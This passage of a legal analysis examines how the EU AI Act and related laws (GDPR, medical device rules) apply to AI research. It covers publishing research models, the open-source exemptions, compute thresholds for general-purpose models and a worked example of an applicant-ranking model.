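Much of the compliance work in a trial on people comes from laws that apply whether or not the AI Act does. The applicant-ranking team needs a lawful basis under the GDPR for using the applicants' data. Consent to the test under Article 61 does not automatically provide one, because Recital 141 treats it as separate from consent to data processing. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, and equality law prohibits discriminatory selection. The university's ethics board may also want to review the study, and Article 60 does not remove any ethics review required by law.

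Medical trials are subject to additional laws. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an AI system for six months with patients' consent and the authorities' approval. If the system is a medical device, the EU's medical device regulation sets rules for clinical investigations, including ethics review and informed consent. If doctors use the system in a trial of a new drug, for instance to select patients, the rules on clinical trials of medicines apply. The silent hospital system's recordings contain health data, which the GDPR protects strictly even if the AI Act treats the work as ordinary development.

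The AI Act adds to these duties for a high-risk system. The hospital would need the market surveillance authority to approve its testing plan, and it would have to register the trial in the EU database and add information to the consent form. Article 60 does not merge these steps with the device regulator's procedure or the ethics review, so the hospital may have to describe the same trial to several bodies.

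## Publishing research models and the open-source exemptions

Machine-learning researchers often publish their code and trained models with their papers so that others can check the results and build on them. In a 2026 paper at ICML, one of the field's main conferences, Wernick and Meding argue that this can bring a research project under the AI Act. This is the best argument that the Act does regulate AI research, because it applies even to researchers who never test anything on the public or sell anything.

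### How publishing could end the exclusion

Conferences such as NeurIPS encourage authors to release their code and models, and Wernick and Meding describe this as standard practice. In their conclusion, they say that conferences require it, but their evidence does not show this. They add that ICML's ethics rules require compliance with the AI Act, so an author may have to consider the Act even if no regulator takes an interest.

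Uploading a model for free can still count as making it available if it happens in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the first upload of a general-purpose model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. They treat the developer who uploads the model, not the company that hosts the repository, as the provider.

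If the upload places the model on the market, Article 2(8) stops applying. Article 2(6) may not apply either, because it refers to systems and models put into service for science and does not mention placing them on the market. Wernick and Meding ask whether uploading might itself count as research. They use the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of research, a systematic investigation aimed at contributing to knowledge, and find arguments both ways. Sharing a model helps other scientists, but a team can finish its own study without sharing anything.

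Article 2(6) may cover more than the act of putting a system into service, though some read it that narrowly. It excludes the systems and models themselves if they meet its test, whereas Article 2(8) excludes activities. A model that a team built and uses only for science could therefore stay outside the Act after the team posts it for other scientists. But anyone can download the model, including a recruiter, so a team relying on this wider reading should state clearly that the release is for research.

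Wernick and Meding also warn that publishing could bring the entire research project under the Act. This overstates the Act's reach, because the team would become the provider only of what it released.

### Objections to the argument

One objection is that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific freedom, so researchers should not be disadvantaged because the Act doesn't mention academic publishing. Wernick and Meding reply that legislators already protected science by writing specific exclusions, none of which mentions publishing. This is a good answer to anyone who wants a general exemption for academics. But courts read EU laws in line with the Charter where the wording allows it, and "commercial activity" is loose enough for them to do so.

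The more important objection is that academic publishing isn't commercial. Under the Blue Guide's test, a university team that posts one model with one paper, charges nothing and has no plans to sell looks much more like an occasional supplier than a business. A company lab that regularly releases free models to attract customers is probably acting commercially. A university group with an industrial sponsor or a planned spin-off is harder to classify.

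The Commission's repository example does not settle the question, because the Commission tells readers to interpret its examples case by case and in line with the Blue Guide. Recital 103 states that making AI components available through open repositories does not in itself count as monetising them. That passage concerns the open-source exemptions, but it suggests that legislators did not regard every upload as a business activity. Wernick and Meding's broader reading, which would cover all professional activity, is possible but would make the word "commercial" nearly redundant. A free, one-off academic release is probably not commercial, but a cautious university lawyer could reasonably want more certainty.

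Wernick and Meding are right that it is a weak objection to say product law applies to finished products while research produces unfinished ones. They argue that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, and that an AI system may never be finished because it may keep adapting after release. If somebody uses an unpolished prototype for hiring, a job applicant can still be rejected because of its output.

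The last objection is that a model on its own is not an AI system. The high-risk duties apply to providers of AI systems, and under Recital 97 a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers might therefore avoid these duties by publishing only the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. But they warn that the Act defines "AI system" very broadly, and that uploading a model to certain repositories could turn it into a system. This seems most likely where the repository lets visitors run the model in a browser.

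### Fines and enforcement

Wernick and Meding concede that research organisations are "an unlikely enforcement priority", but worry that university legal departments will advise against publishing anyway. By analogy with the GDPR, they estimate that the probability of the Act influencing research could exceed 50%. Part of their evidence is a study in which only about a sixth of doctors said they were very familiar with the GDPR. This shows that people learn new rules slowly, but it is little evidence of whether researchers will publish less.

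Under Article 99(8) of the EU AI Act, each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a public university might not face a fine at all. Public universities in different countries could therefore face different penalties for publishing the same system. A private university or a company laboratory might not benefit from this rule.

The rule also concerns national penalties. The Commission fines providers of general-purpose models separately under Article 101, by up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It could probably still fine universities that a country has exempted from national penalties.

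Independent experts submitted the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models on 10 July 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, and providers now use it to show that they comply with the rules. Wernick and Meding's account is out of date on this point, since it describes the code as a draft of about 50 pages whose details are still under negotiation. The code is voluntary, and its safety commitments are for models with systemic risk, which few universities could afford to train.

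### Open-source systems

Article 2(12), in the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption does not cover systems placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems, or those that fall under Article 5 (prohibited practices) or Article 50 (transparency). It therefore covers only systems that the Act would hardly regulate anyway. One of the few duties it can remove is the general duty to support AI literacy among staff.

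An open licence would therefore not exempt the applicant-ranking system if the team released it for hiring. It would also not exempt an image generator covered by the new ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images. The ban can cover a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images and lacks adequate safeguards against them. According to a recital in the European Union's 2026 amendment, the corrections expected after misuse depend on how the developer distributed the system, including through open-source releases. This matters for research groups because they cannot fix copies that others have already downloaded.

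Article 25(4) is more useful to researchers. Anyone who supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must normally have a written agreement with the system's provider about information and technical help. Suppliers who publish tools or components other than general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence are exempt. A recruitment company could therefore build its product on the team's openly licensed ranking model without the team having to sign such an agreement.

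### Open general-purpose models

Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development and prototyping from its definition of a general-purpose model, but only until they are released, so it raises the same question about uploads as Article 2(8).

Recital 109 is broader and excludes people who develop or use models for scientific research from the duties for general-purpose models, though it encourages them to comply voluntarily. It does not limit this exclusion to the period before release. Wernick and Meding mention the recital but give it little weight, although it is probably the best textual support for an academic group that publishes a language model. However, a recital cannot create an exemption that the articles do not contain.

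If the duties do apply, an open licence removes some of them. Article 53 of the EU AI Act lists four main duties, and its second paragraph removes two of them for open models. For these models, Article 54(6) also removes the duty of providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Open model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk, open or not |
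|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Recitals 102 and 104 explain why the exemption is only partial. Publishing a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use already makes it fairly transparent, so further documentation adds less. But the weights do not show what the developers trained the model on or whether they respected copyright. An academic group that trained a language model on web pages would still have to identify and respect copyright holders' opt-outs, and publish a summary of its training data using the Commission's template.

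To qualify for the open-source exemptions, a model's licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission therefore does not accept licences limited to research or non-commercial use. A model that is free for academics but not for companies doesn't qualify either, because the Commission treats charging companies as making money from the model.

Restricting a model to research supports the argument that its only purpose is science, but it forfeits the open-source exemption for general-purpose models. A group could also lose the exemption by asking for names and affiliations on a download form merely to count its users. The European Commission allows reasonable checks on users, but it treats collecting personal data in exchange for access like charging a price, unless the data serves only the model's security.

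Licences may include proportionate terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A term that prohibits ranking real job applicants might qualify, but Wernick and Meding say it is uncertain how far such terms limit a researcher's liability.

### How large a model has to be

These duties matter only if the model is general-purpose. The European Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough guide. A model is likely to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. For many language models, the guidelines estimate compute as:

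training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers the model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter for each token to make a prediction, and four more to calculate how to correct it.

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations, 16% below the threshold of 10²³. Training one with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³, roughly seven times the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the smaller model's true figure could be above the threshold.

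The threshold is only indicative. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while an unusually capable model below 10²³ might be. The European Commission also considered academic work when it set the figure. Its earlier list of example models included several below 10²³, but academic groups and non-profits had trained these only for research, and the Commission judged them "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope". Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the final guidelines with the consultation draft, which had proposed 10²². The 7-billion-parameter model would have been well above that.

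A footnote in non-binding guidelines does not create an exemption, so an academic model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP could still be in scope. But this footnote, like Recital 109, suggests that the Commission is not seeking out universities to regulate.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, and the open-source exemptions no longer apply to it. The 8-billion-parameter model would need about fourteen times as much compute to reach that threshold. Both thresholds appear to stand. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, still gives the lower one as 10²³, and the 2026 amendment did not change the article that contains the 10²⁵ presumption. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold itself, and experts and governments have urged it to. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi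 (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

Most academic groups adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they normally become providers of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. If the applicant-ranking team fine-tuned that model on 100,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each, it would use about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

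### Uploading the ranking model

Suppose the team uploads only the weights of its applicant-ranking model, with a description and an open licence. The model can only score applications, so it is not general-purpose, however much compute the team used. It is not a system on the usual reading either, so the high-risk duties do not apply to the team. A company that adds an interface and sells the result for recruitment becomes the provider of that system. If the team also uploads a program that loads the weights and ranks a folder of CVs, the package may be a complete system, so the team's position is less certain.

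The team then adds a web page where anyone can upload CVs and receive a ranking. This is an AI system, whose classification depends on its intended purpose. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as summarised by Mayer Brown, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main input to the hiring decision. A provider that presents a system as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses is treated as intending them. If the page invites recruiters to try the tool on their own applicants, the open licence will not exempt it.

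Arguing that a university isn't acting commercially may not help either. Putting a system into service doesn't require a commercial activity, as placing it on the market does, and the team would be supplying the system directly to recruiters for its intended purpose. Wernick and Meding's case is therefore stronger for working demos than for weights, though not for the reason they emphasise.

The team could describe the demo as a research tool and forbid its use in real hiring. Wernick and Meding suggest labelling such releases "pre-compliance research publications", but they doubt that a label would protect a system with obvious risks to fundamental rights. Letting visitors rank only a fixed set of invented CVs would be safer. They could still see how the model behaves, but nobody could use the page to choose staff.

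Even the riskier demo would not trigger the high-risk duties yet, because they start to apply to hiring systems on 2 December 2027. The European Union's amendment also confirms that a system lawfully released before that date can stay available afterwards without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. A team could lose this protection if it updates its demo significantly after that date. Mayer Brown considers the position of public authorities that operate such systems unclear, so a public university should not rely too heavily on the protection.
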